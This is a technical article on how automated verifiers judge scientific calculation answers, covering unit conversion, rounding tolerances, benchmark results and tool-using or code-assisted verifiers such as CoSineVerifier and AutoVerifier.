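In one of Feng and colleagues' worked cases, the question gives a folding pattern for an RNA molecule and asks for a sequence of bases that would produce it. The verifier rejects the response after correctly finding that it differs from the reference sequence. But many sequences can fold into the same pattern, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the response is wrong. Checking it properly would take software that predicts how RNA folds.

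### What stronger models have changed

General-purpose models have improved as verifiers since 2024, but not on every benchmark. The table combines results from four papers. The GPT-4o and o3 figures come from Feng and colleagues, except for GPT-4o's VerifierBench figure, which comes from Liu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5, and Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-Mini.

| Model | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
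|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| o3 | | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 90.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 90.8% | 90.3% | 86.8% |

The newer models scored higher than the older ones by about 15 points on VerifierBench and six on VerifyBench-Hard. Part of the gain on VerifierBench may come from the test format, since GPT-4o had to give its verdict there without reasoning and GPT-5 did not. On SCI-VerifyBench, the newer models did no better. Differences in set-up may hide some progress, because CompassVerifier also scored lower in Zheng and colleagues' tests than in Feng and colleagues'. Still, GPT-5.4-Mini scored less than a point above GPT-4o, so better arithmetic evidently doesn't solve most of the remaining difficulty in this benchmark.

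The make-up of SCI-VerifyBench may explain this. Zheng and colleagues used separate prompts to generate equivalent answers for each subject: nine for chemistry, five for biology and three each for mathematics and physics. In chemistry and biology, equivalence often depends on names and notation. Some of the prompts contain false equivalents, which may also have left doubtful labels in the benchmark.

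The solar-cell experiment is a better test of calculation because it largely removes the other two causes of error. A program computed the reference answers, and the judges received a written tolerance for each type of question. They still had to find the claim in the response and apply the rule, for example by working out whether an efficiency of 20.9% is within 1% of 21.1%. (It is, but only just.)

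| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 |

For Claude Opus 5.5, arithmetic at this level is no longer much of a limit. Its agreement with the computed verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.98 overall, 0.90 on comparisons between materials and 0.92 on trends over time. Those two kinds of question required the response to give the right direction and a size within 25% of the reference. Han and colleagues ran the model as an agent that may have been able to run code, so its score may not measure unaided arithmetic. The calculations were also short, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would compare large matrices or long formulas without tools.

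The two Qwen models made many more errors under the same rules. Arithmetic may not explain all of them, since a small model can also misread a response or ignore the tolerance, and Han and colleagues ran both models in a compressed form. But vague conventions and human labelling mistakes cannot explain much of the gap. Developers who need millions of verdicts are most likely to use models of this size, so the limits of a verifier's competence still matter most where the cost per verdict has to be low.

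## Setting rules for units, rounding and tolerance

Even a verifier that calculates perfectly needs rules about which differences matter. Suppose a question asks how much energy an electron gains when 2.0 volts accelerate it. The reference answer is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules (J). The response is 2.0 electronvolts (eV), a much smaller unit that physicists use for single particles. One electronvolt is about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, so the response equals 3.204 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, about 0.14% more than the reference.

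The response is right by definition, because an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. The 0.14% difference comes from rounding in the reference. A verifier with a 1% tolerance accepts the response and one with a 0.1% tolerance rejects it, even though both calculate the difference correctly.

Models do not reliably choose a sensible tolerance on their own. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), model graders rejected a GPT-3.5 answer even though normal rounding or unit conversion could explain its difference from the textbook value. When the graders were given the correct solution, they accepted fewer wrong answers, but the number of right answers they marked down rose from 9 to 12. The counts are small, but the increase makes sense because a solution gives the grader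 a number to match without indicating how closely. By contrast, the strongest judge in the solar-cell experiment was given a written tolerance and rejected very few right answers.

### Missing units

Suppose a response gives only the number 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The response is complete if the question asks for the energy in joules. If the question names no unit, a verifier that fills in "joules" is completing the response with the unit from the reference. A bare 2.0, which is the same energy in electronvolts, is right if the question asks for electronvolts but wrong if it asks for joules.

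Zhao and colleagues turned this into an explicit rule. Their code accepts 6.79 without a unit when the reference is 6.79 newton metres, because the question asks for the torque in that unit. The response must also end in a single number. If it contains several final numbers or a unit that the code does not support, the code gives no verdict and leaves the case to a language model.

AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 problems in atmospheric science, uses a more lenient rule. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. The grader converts units only when both the response and the reference state them. Otherwise the numbers must match without conversion, so the grader in effect assumes that a number without a unit is in the reference's unit. This is safe if the question names the unit,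 as the paper's sample problem does by asking for micrograms per cubic metre.

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the strictest rule. Its grading rubric includes a separate mark for the unit, which is zero if the unit is missing or does not match the reference's, and also requires a unit for full correctness marks. Separate marks are useful when stating the unit is part of the exercise, but a verifier that gives only a yes-or-no verdict has to either fail the whole answer for a missing unit or ignore it.

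When the question fixes the unit, accepting a bare number probably lets in few wrong answers. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, experts read a sample of wrong answers and found almost no unit or dimension errors. The mistakes usually came earlier in the derivation. Rejecting every bare number would mostly penalize answers for omitting a unit the question had already given.

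### Conversions

Most conventions accept any unit that measures the same quantity. In their collection of error patterns, Liu and colleagues count a response in different units as correct if the values agree after conversion. In the electron example, a checker that discards units, as Math-Verify does, rejects the correct answer 2.0 eV because 2.0 is not 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, and accepts 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ eV, which is too small by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁸.

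Before comparing numbers, a verifier should check that both answers have the same physical dimension, meaning the same combination of mass, length, time and other base quantities. *TriPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, does this after converting both answers to SI units. The check would reject a charge of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs when the reference answer is an energy equal to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, even though the numbers match.

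However, some different quantities have the same dimension. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations for radiation therapy and medical imaging, converts units with the Python library pint but treats the gray and the sievert as different units, although both are joules per kilogram. The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and the sievert weights that energy by how harmful the type of radiation is. For alpha particles the weight is 20, so a converter that treated the two units as equal would be wrong by a factor of 20. Torque and energy cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since a newton metre has the same dimension as a joule.

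Temperature needs its own rule because the Celsius and Kelvin scales start from different zeros. If the reference is 27 °C and the response is 20 °C, the response is 26% too low in degrees Celsius but only 2.3% too low in kelvins. A 5% tolerance would therefore reject it in Celsius and accept it in kelvins. A temperature rise of 7 °C is also a rise of 7 K, so a converter that adds 273 to it gives the wrong value.

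The convention also has to cover questions that ask for a particular unit. If the question about the electron ends with "in joules", 2.0 eV is the right energy in the wrong unit. Liu and colleagues accept converted units but reject a formula that breaks a format the question specifies, so their patterns do not clearly cover this case. A reasonable rule is to accept an equivalent value in another unit unless the question tests the conversion. This question does, because going from 2.0 volts to 2.0 eV takes no calculation, so 2.0 eV would be marked wrong under this rule.

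Differences in units can also lead a careful audit to flag correct answer keys. Ran and colleagues used several models to look for faulty keys in another atmospheric-science benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, and flagged 21 of its 67 problem templates. A final check that took units into account cleared two of the 21, whose keys were correct but in a different unit.

### Constants

The 0.14% difference in the electron example disappears if the verifier uses the rounded value found in many textbooks, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J per electronvolt. Then 2.0 eV is exactly 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J and passes at any tolerance. With the more precise constant, the same answer fails at 0.1%, so the result at a tolerance that tight depends on which constant the converter uses.

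Other constants make larger differences. Using 10 m/s² instead of 9.8 for gravitational acceleration changes a proportional answer by 2%, enough to fail a 1% tolerance. The simplest remedy is to state the value in the question. Otherwise, the tolerance has to cover the answers produced by every value a competent solver might use, or the answer key has to list those answers.

Sometimes a single tolerance cannot work for both applied and exact problems. In Zhao and colleagues' example, 1 + 3.14 can stand for 1 + π in an applied problem but not in an exact one. The two values differ by only 0.04%, so any tolerance wide enough for the applied problem would also accept the wrong answer to the exact one. The verifier has to determine from the question whether rounding is allowed before it compares the numbers.

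Professional procedures contain constants that the question may not mention. One of Nusrat's tasks is to calibrate a radiation beam using the TG-51 protocol, which corrects readings to a temperature of 22 °C. Claude Opus 5.5 once used 20 °C, the reference temperature in an international code of practice. The correction is proportional to absolute temperature, so this changed the result by about 0.7%, and the answer failed because the tolerance for these items is 0.5%. The failure was fair because the item named the protocol, but the wrong answer would have passed with a tolerance of 1%.

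Other items in MedPhysBench ask how thick a shielding wall must be but leave out a factor that depends on how often the beam points in each direction. The reference answer uses 1 for this factor, following an equation in the governing report, but the report's worked examples use 1/4 at the relevant angle. Using 1/4 made the wall between 4.8% and 27.9% thinner in every case Nusrat generated at that angle. Nine answers from six models used 1/4 on such an item, and the grader marked them all wrong. Better arithmetic would not have changed those verdicts, and a tolerance wide enough to accept every such answer would have been too wide to be useful for anything else. Nusrat plans to state the factor in the next version.

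### What counts as rounding

Once the units and constants agree, the verifier has to decide whether the remaining difference is small enough. Let p be the number in the response and g the number in the reference. An absolute tolerance t accepts the response if

|p − g| ≤ t

and a relative tolerance τ (tau) accepts it if

|p − g| ≤ τ × |g|

An absolute tolerance works when all the answers are of similar size, such as percentages or exam marks. It fails for very small quantities. In the electron example, a verifier with t = 10⁻⁸ J would accept 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ J, which is ten times too large, and would also accept zero.

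A relative tolerance scales with the reference, so any reasonable setting rejects an answer with the wrong power of ten. The next table applies four rules to variations on the example. The last three rules convert units first and treat a number without a unit as joules.

| Response | Ignore units, 1% relative | Convert, 1% relative | Convert, 0.1% relative | Convert, 10⁻⁸ J absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
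| 2.0 eV | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, no unit | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 2.0, no unit | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ eV | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Only converting units and allowing a 1% relative tolerance gives a sensible verdict in every row. Even then, the verdicts on the two numbers without units depend on the question asking for joules.

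A relative tolerance does not work when the reference is zero, because it allows no difference at all. Ran and colleagues switch to an absolute comparison in this case and accept any value up to 0.05. Whether that is strict or lenient depends on the unit. If the reference were an energy of 0 J, the rule would accept 2.0 eV and any other energy on the scale of a single atom. A safer rule for zero gives each question its own absolute limit, in the unit of the answer.

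#### Whole numbers

A relative tolerance can also accept a count that is off by one if the count is large. Xin gave the four audited checkers wrong answers that were off by exactly one. The cascade of tests, which used a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, rejected all 1,081 wrong answers with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every wrong answer.

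The jump comes at 10,000 because a difference of one is exactly 0.01% of that reference. The overall false acceptance rate of 16% does not show this threshold. For any relative tolerance τ, the threshold is 1/τ, so a checker with a 5% tolerance starts accepting off-by-one answers when the reference reaches 20.

The usual solution is to require an exact match for whole numbers. *TIRE* (2026), which generates physics problems for training, describes scoring TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, with a 4% tolerance for real numbers and an exact match for integers. But a whole number in the reference can be either a count or a measurement. If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 is wrong for the number of ways to seat some guests but almost certainly fine for a distance in metres. The developer should therefore use the question to determine whether each reference is a count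 or a measurement, and record this with the reference.

#### Significant figures

A verifier can also compare numbers by significant figures. It rounds the response to as many digits as the reference has and checks whether the two numbers match. In the electron example, 3.204 × 10⁻¹⁹ rounds to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the response passes.

This rule amounts to a relative tolerance that varies with the leading digits. A reference of 3.2 could stand for anything between 3.15 and 3.25, a margin of about ±1.6%. For a reference of 1.0 the margin is about ±5%, and for 9.9 it is only ±0.5%. A tolerance tighter than the margin makes little sense unless the reference is exact, because it rejects values that may well have been rounded to give the reference, as the 0.1% tolerance does in the electron example.

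The developer also has to choose whether to round to the precision of the reference or of the response. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from physics textbooks and olympiads, uses the reference's precision. A prompt in *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which analyses errors in medical calculations, uses the response's, so the judge rounds to one decimal place if the response is 10.7 and to two if it is 10.65. Used alone, the second method makes it easier to pass by giving fewer digits. A response of 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J would pass against a reference of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, although it is 6% too low, because the reference rounds to 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J.

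One of Liu and colleagues' patterns rejects a response that gives more decimal places than the reference but doesn't round to it. For example, it would reject 3.26 when the reference is 3.2, because 3.26 rounds to 3.3. Trailing zeros are harder to judge because 3,200 on its own could have two significant figures or four.

### Choosing the size of the tolerance

Benchmarks of scientific calculation differ widely in how much error they allow. The last column of this table shows the result of applying each rule to a measured quantity that is 3% too high.

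| Benchmark or reward | Rule | Answer 3% too high |
|---|---|---|
| SciBench, as scored in *TIRE* | 5% relative | accept |
| AtmosCoder-Bench | 5% relative, after conversion | accept |
| TheoremQA, as scored in *TIRE* | 4% relative, exact for integers | accept |
| *TriPhysBench* | full credit up to 2%, none beyond 30% | partial credit |
| MedPhysBench | 0.5% to 2%, depending on the calculation | reject |

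Some rules are tighter still. *Physics-R1* (2026) uses a 1% tolerance in a training reward. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which covers everyday calculations, gives an answer of 0.003839 newtons instead of 0.003827 as an example of a unit or rounding error, though the two differ by only 0.3%. OlympiadBench stores a tolerance with each question where possible, and the scoring in *TIRE* uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ for questions without one.

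A tolerance that is too tight rejects correct work. The strict matcher in *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of interactive physics problems, marked 35 responses wrong that had used the correct formula and missed the tolerance only because of rounding. These responses came from ten of the benchmark's scenes, which suggests that a few answers were especially sensitive to rounding. Setting the tolerance separately for each question would handle these cases better than loosening it for the whole benchmark.

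Nusrat gives a method for calculating such a tolerance. For each type of calculation and level of difficulty, a program takes 300 items and changes every decimal input by a random amount of up to 0.05%, to imitate rounding. It does this 20 times per item and records the largest change in each item's answer. Nusrat takes the 99th percentile of these changes, adds the rounding of the final answer, and picks the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the total.

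In the electron example, the energy is proportional to the voltage, so changing the voltage by 0.05% changes the answer by 0.05%. Rounding the answer to two digits, 3.2, can change it by as much as 1.6%. The total is about 1.6%, and the smallest listed value that covers it is 2%.

The method assumes that solvers keep enough digits in their intermediate results. For one group of radiation-dose calculations, Nusrat raised the tolerance from 1% to 2% because solvers have to calculate and round several distances along the way. In 10,000 test cases, that extra rounding changed the dose by at most 1.0%.

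#### Mistakes smaller than the tolerance

A verifier cannot detect a mistake that changes the answer by less than the tolerance. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist might make and calculated how often the grader would catch each one at each difficulty level where it applies. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader caught it in 71% to 100% of cases. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, it caught at most 48%. It never caught the omission of two of the corrections in the hardest TG-51 calculations.

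The choice of tolerance matters most when a model makes the same small mistake repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for distance in 19 of 20 treatment calculations, which made those answers between 3.0% and 6.5% too high. MedPhysBench allows 1% for these calculations, so the grader marked them wrong. With the 5% tolerance common in other benchmarks, some would have passed, and the mistake would have looked occasional.

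On the other hand, Ran and colleagues found that widening the tolerance had little effect on overall scores. They regraded six models' answers to the 670 problems in AtmosSci-Bench at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Going from 5% to 20% raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.4 points and did not change the ranking, so most wrong answers must have been far from the reference. The models computed these answers by running code, which leaves little rounding error, and the study did not test tolerances below 5%. The result supports using a loose tolerance to rank models on textbook problems, but not to decide whether a particular dose is right.

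### Writing the convention down

The judging prompt for StudyBench is an example of a written convention. It accepts equivalent units, such as 20 kT for 2 × 10⁴ T, and any value that rounds to the reference at the reference's precision. It allows an error of about 2% for estimates, but any tolerance given in the reference solution takes precedence. A response may also use the symbol for a physical constant in place of its value, such as c for 3 × 10⁸ m/s.

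A judge following the prompt would accept 2.0 eV in the electron example. But the prompt does not cover missing units or questions that require a particular unit, and it permits "reasonable rounding" without defining it, so two judges could follow it faithfully and still disagree.

One prompt for a whole benchmark also cannot contain the details that vary by question. Each reference answer should specify the unit, whether the response must state it, whether the number is a count or a measurement, the tolerance, and any alternative values. AtmosCoder-Bench does part of this by listing several accepted values where more than one convention, such as for sign, is legitimate. Recording these details takes longer than writing a single prompt, but the question writer usually knows them already, and without them the verifier has to guess.

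### What the verifier benchmarks leave out

The main benchmarks for verifiers avoid most of these decisions. The judging prompt for VerifyBench tells the model to treat units, and whether an answer is approximate, as irrelevant details. A judge that followed it literally would accept 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ eV when the correct answer is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J. The benchmark divides its numerical answers into eight kinds, including integers, radicals, complex numbers and angles, but has none for physical quantities, so few of its items can depend on a unit.

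Liu and colleagues removed numerical answers from VerifierBench when the threshold for acceptance was ambiguous, because they wanted clear yes-or-no cases and thought the others needed special tools or expert knowledge. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the cases where a verifier must apply a tolerance that the question does not make obvious. Scientific reasoning makes up only 13% of the remaining items.

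High scores on these two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier handles units. A verifier could do well on both and still reject 2.0 eV or treat grays as sieverts.

Nusrat's tests of the MedPhysBench grader are a better model for developers. They alter reference answers so that the correct verdict is known. The grader accepted all 9,000 answers that were off by 0.9 times the tolerance and rejected all 9,000 that were off by 1.1 times. It also accepted all 7,334 answers that gave the right value in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 that gave it in an incompatible unit. A developer can generate the same kinds of cases to test a language-model verifier without human labelling, as long as the convention is precise enough for a program to apply.

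## Adding a calculator or checked code

A verifier can pass calculations to a program while it judges an answer, or its developers can write code beforehand that settles some comparisons without the model. Feng and colleagues took the first approach and trained a version of CoSineVerifier that can call a calculator. Zhao and colleagues took the second and built AutoVerifier around small pieces of tested code that run before the model does.

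### A verifier that writes its own calculations

CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B has two tools, a Python interpreter and a unit converter. After reading the question, the reference answer and the response, it either gives a verdict straight away or writes a tool call. Separate software runs the call in a sandbox, isolated so that faulty code can do no harm, and returns the output to the model. The model then writes a sentence or two of explanation and its verdict.

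For the problem of the block on a moving wedge, the model copied both square-root expressions into a short Python program that printed their decimal values. The program ran in about 0.03 seconds, and the model then only had to compare the two values, which differed.

Formulas that contain a variable need a different test. The verifier's prompt recommends checking the algebra step by step and, if doubt remains, evaluating both formulas at several points. If the formulas differ at any point, they are not equivalent, but they can agree at a few points without being equivalent, as x² and x do at 0 and 1. Randomly chosen values are therefore a better test than convenient ones.

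### Training it to use the tools

Reinforcement learning alone made the starting model worse because it could not yet call tools reliably. Feng and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples of good tool use. They collected traces, which record a tool call, its output and the verdict that followed, and kept those with the right verdict. They also removed the model's internal reasoning and discarded traces longer than 200 tokens to teach the verifier to be brief.

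The main text of their paper reports 29,339 such traces. Its appendix describes a set of 8,523 examples for the same stage: 2,500 that use Python, 1,500 that convert units, 3,000 that use no tool and 1,523 synthetic examples of rare errors. The examples without a tool show the model when a call is unnecessary.

The fine-tuning loss excluded tool outputs. Software produces that text, so the verifier does not need to learn to write it, and training on it might lead the verifier to generate its own result instead of using the tool's.

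The second stage used DAPO, which also trained SCI-Verifier, on the 9,456 hard examples that o3 had written. Feng and colleagues added a bonus for tool use to the reward for a correct verdict, and the table gives the total.

| | With a tool | Without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

In both rows, using a tool adds 0.5, whether or not the case needs one. Let p be the model's accuracy when it uses a tool and n its accuracy when it does not. The expected reward is 1.5p with a tool and 1.5n − 0.5 without, so using a tool pays whenever

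p > n − 1/3

For example, a model that is right 95% of the time without a tool and 70% of the time with one would earn an average reward of 0.925 without it and 1.05 with it, so the reward would favour using the tool even though the model is less accurate with it.

DAPO reduces this problem by skipping examples on which every verdict is right, so easy cases don't directly teach the model to make pointless calls. But the bonus still applies when some verdicts are right and others wrong, and the model could learn the habit on those examples and carry it over to easy ones.

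A reward can also discourage unnecessary tool calls. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of TIR-Judge, a judge that can run Python but is not given a reference answer. A correct judgement receives a reward of 1 if the code runs without errors, the judge makes no more than three calls and the output has the required format. A correct judgement that fails any of these conditions receives 0.1, and a wrong judgement receives 0. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge can receive the full reward only if it uses no tools.

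After reinforcement learning, CoSineVerifier's accuracy on the cases where it used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that this stage teaches the model to use tools well, not just to call them. But the model chooses when to call a tool, so the two figures may cover different cases. If training led it to use tools on easier cases too, as the bonus encourages, accuracy would rise even if its calls were no better. Testing both versions on the same cases would show whether a different mix of cases explains the gain.

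### How much of the improvement comes from the tool

CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B outperformed every other verifier in Feng and colleagues' tests. The table compares it with the model it started from, the label-only versions of CoSineVerifier, and o3.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
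| Its starting model, prompted to reason | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
| CoSineVerifier-4B, label-only | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 1 |
| CoSineVerifier-32B, label-only | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 1 |
| o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 207 |

The tool-using model beat the label-only model of the same size by 6.5 points on VerifyBench-Hard and 3.8 on SCI-VerifyBench. The tool shouldn't get credit for all of this gain, because the tool-using model also writes out some reasoning, went through reinforcement learning, trained on different examples and started from a later release of Qwen3-4B. When Feng and colleagues prompted both starting models to reason, the later one scored 3.8 points higher on VerifyBench-Hard, but only 0.4 higher on SCI-VerifyBench.

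Their ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, do not separate these influences either, because every version kept the tools. Without the initial fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply and the model often got stuck calling tools repeatedly. Accuracy also fell when either reinforcement learning or the synthetic examples were removed. Separating the influences would require training the same model on the same cases, with reasoning and reinforcement learning but no interpreter.

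Xu, Chen and colleagues trained a version of TIR-Judge on the same data but with code execution switched off during reinforcement learning. The version that could run code was consistently more accurate at judging reasoning and checking whether responses followed precise instructions, such as using a letter at least 40 times. The text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. This is good evidence that a tool can help beyond the effect of extra training. The benefit may be smaller for an answer verifier, which has a reference answer and so has less to work out than a judge without one.

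Giving a small model an interpreter helps much less if the model isn't also trained to use it. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of right and wrong responses. The model either chose between two responses or scored each one separately. The next table shows the results.

| Task for Qwen3-8B | No tool | With Python, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two, all subjects | 65.5% | 65.7% |
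| Choosing between two, mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| Scoring separately, all subjects | 61.1% | 56.7% |
| Scoring separately, mathematics | 64.2% | 72.4% |

Python helped with mathematics even before training, but losses on other subjects cancelled or outweighed the gain. A developer who cannot train a verifier might therefore offer the tool only on questions with numerical or algebraic answers. After training, the 8B judge averaged 75.7% when choosing between two responses.

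### Turning recurring errors into code

AutoVerifier adds code around a language model without changing its weights. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-Mini as the verifier on 5,000 labelled examples, kept separate from the benchmarks, and grouped its errors by type of answer and type of mistake. GPT-5.5 then described each recurring mistake in a "rule card", with instructions on when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to give no verdict, along with examples for and against.

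If ordinary code can make the comparison, GPT-5.5 turns the card into a code module that outputs "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". If the comparison needs judgement, the lesson goes into the model's prompt instead. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a related method that searches for a small set of executable checks, such as one that rejects a response with several different final answers.

To accept 6.79 for 6.79 N·m in the earlier torque example, the module has to find the final number, confirm that the question supplies the missing unit and compare the values, all without using the language model.

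A careless version of this rule would accept any response that contains 6.79. The card therefore includes counterexamples, such as a response that reaches 6.79 partway through but gives a different final answer. The module must reject these or abstain. It also abstains if the response contains an expression that the code cannot parse.

Before adding a module, Zhao and colleagues test it in four ways:

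- It has to give the labelled verdict on the examples that motivated it.
- It must not give a wrong verdict on the counterexamples.
- It has to cover cases that existing modules miss.
- A replay of the whole construction pool must show no new errors by the code.

After ten rounds, the library covered 63 kinds of behaviour and gave verdicts on 2,109 of the 5,000 construction examples. Most of these verdicts came from simple rules. The first round, which mainly matched final answers exactly, covered 1,117 examples, and the last five rounds together added 269.

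The tests reject most of GPT-5.5's proposals. Zhao and colleagues took 200 candidate modules from their records and checked which ones weaker tests would have admitted. Some records lacked the necessary data, so the number of candidates varies.

| Tests applied | Candidates | Admitted | Errors on replay | Counterexamples failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All except the counterexamples | 88 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
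| All except the full replay | 186 | 51 | 17 | 0 |
| Motivating examples only | 186 | 95 | 36 | 286 |

Half of the candidate rules passed when tested only on the examples they were based on. Developers who ask a model for rules and test them only on a few familiar cases will therefore accept many bad ones.

Replay only tests whether a module agrees with the labels in the pool. Some of those labels come from VAR, the xVerify dataset, where GPT-4o did most of the labelling. A module that repeats a labelling mistake can therefore pass the replay, while one that contradicts the mistake will fail.

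### What the code adds

GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's improved prompt averaged 91.29% accuracy on four benchmarks. Running the code modules first raised the average to 93.05%. Because the two setups differed only in the code, this comparison measures the code's effect much more directly than the CoSineVerifier results measure a calculator's.

| Benchmark | Prompt alone | Prompt and code | Settled by code | Model errors corrected |
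|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 96.20% | 96.75% | 26.65% | 11 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.49% | 92.43% | 38.04% | 19 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 86.80% | 89.92% | 35.88% | 78 |
| VerifierBench | 91.66% | 93.11% | 30.64% | 41 |

The code settled 2,665 of the 8,295 cases, which cut the number of model calls by 32.13%. The model alone would have given the same verdict in 2,516 of those cases, so all of the accuracy gain came from the other 149.

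Only part of the gain came from having rules do the calculation instead of the model, as the earlier breakdown of these corrections suggested. Zhao and colleagues switched off one group of rules at a time and sent its cases back to the model. Average accuracy fell by 0.26 points without the rules for numbers and units and by 0.21 without those for symbolic mathematics and intervals, together about a quarter of the total gain. The largest loss, 0.43 points, came from removing the rules for invalid or contradictory responses. These rules mattered most on SCI-VerifyBench, so even on scientific answers, much of the improvement didn't come from arithmetic.

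Generic rules did not produce the same benefit. Zhao and colleagues tried a small set of rules that compared option letters, yes-or-no answers, exact strings and exact numbers. The rules settled 502 cases but overturned 15 of the model's correct verdicts, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The conditions under which a module abstains seem to matter as much as how it compares answers.

All 2,665 verdicts by AutoVerifier's code agreed with the benchmark labels. That is surprising for code written before the test, especially since the team attributed many of the system's remaining disagreements to doubtful labels, and correct code should sometimes contradict a wrong label. The modules may not cover the kinds of answer where labels are doubtful. Zhao and colleagues also checked for leakage and found no benchmark item copied into the construction pool, although 84 combinations of question and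 reference were nearly identical. A developer should still expect some errors on new data and have a person check a sample of the code's verdicts.

### Comparing the two approaches

Zhao and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.4-Mini with Qwen3-4B and left the code unchanged. This allows a comparison with CoSineVerifier at the same model size. The CoSineVerifier scores are the ones Feng and colleagues reported.

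| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 95.4% | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with code modules | 96.4% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with code modules | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% |

The scores of CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B and the full AutoVerifier system differ by about half a point at most, which is within the sampling error of these benchmarks. When its code is backed by a 4B model, AutoVerifier scores about the same as CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B on the first two benchmarks but 3.3 points lower on SCI-VerifyBench.

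CoSineVerifier's advantage on VerifyBench-Hard depends on which score for Qwen3-4B without code it is compared with. Zhao and colleagues measured 90.4%, and Feng and colleagues 80.3% for a model of the same name. Prompts and other details of the set-up can evidently change the score by ten points. With the better set-up, Qwen3-4B comes within 1.5 points of CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B without tools or verifier training. The case for training a verifier to use tools is stronger on SCI-VerifyBench, where the difference is about six points.

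The approaches differ more in how they run and how people maintain them.

| | CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | AutoVerifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | the verifier, separately for each case | GPT-5.5, once, before use |
| Cases that need no model | none | about a third |
| Record of a verdict | any tool call and its output, with a short explanation | the rule that applied, or the model's verdict |
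| Adding a convention | change the prompt and perhaps retrain | add or revise a module and replay the pool |

**Latency.** CoSineVerifier reads every response and, when it uses a tool, waits for the result before it continues writing. The wait is short for a program as simple as the one for the wedge problem. Feng and colleagues timed 1,000 prompts on four A800 GPUs and found that the tools added no significant delay, partly because the model writes so little. AutoVerifier's code handles a third of cases without generating any tokens, but the rest go to a model and take as long as that model does.

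The savings on model calls are unlikely to cover the cost of building AutoVerifier quickly. Zhao and colleagues' sessions with coding agents used 6.97 billion tokens, mostly cached input, which would cost about $5,100 at GPT-5.5's prices. At the invented price of $350 per million label-only verdicts from the earlier cost example, avoiding 32% of calls saves about $112 per million verdicts. The developer would need about 45 million verdicts to recover the cost. Better accuracy and a clearer record of decisions are stronger reasons to build such a system.

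**Auditability.** A person can read one of AutoVerifier's modules, find every case it decided and correct them all with one change. CoSineVerifier's program shows exactly what the verifier calculated in one case, but the verifier may use a different program for the next. However, AutoVerifier leaves its hardest cases to a model that gives a verdict without any calculation to inspect.

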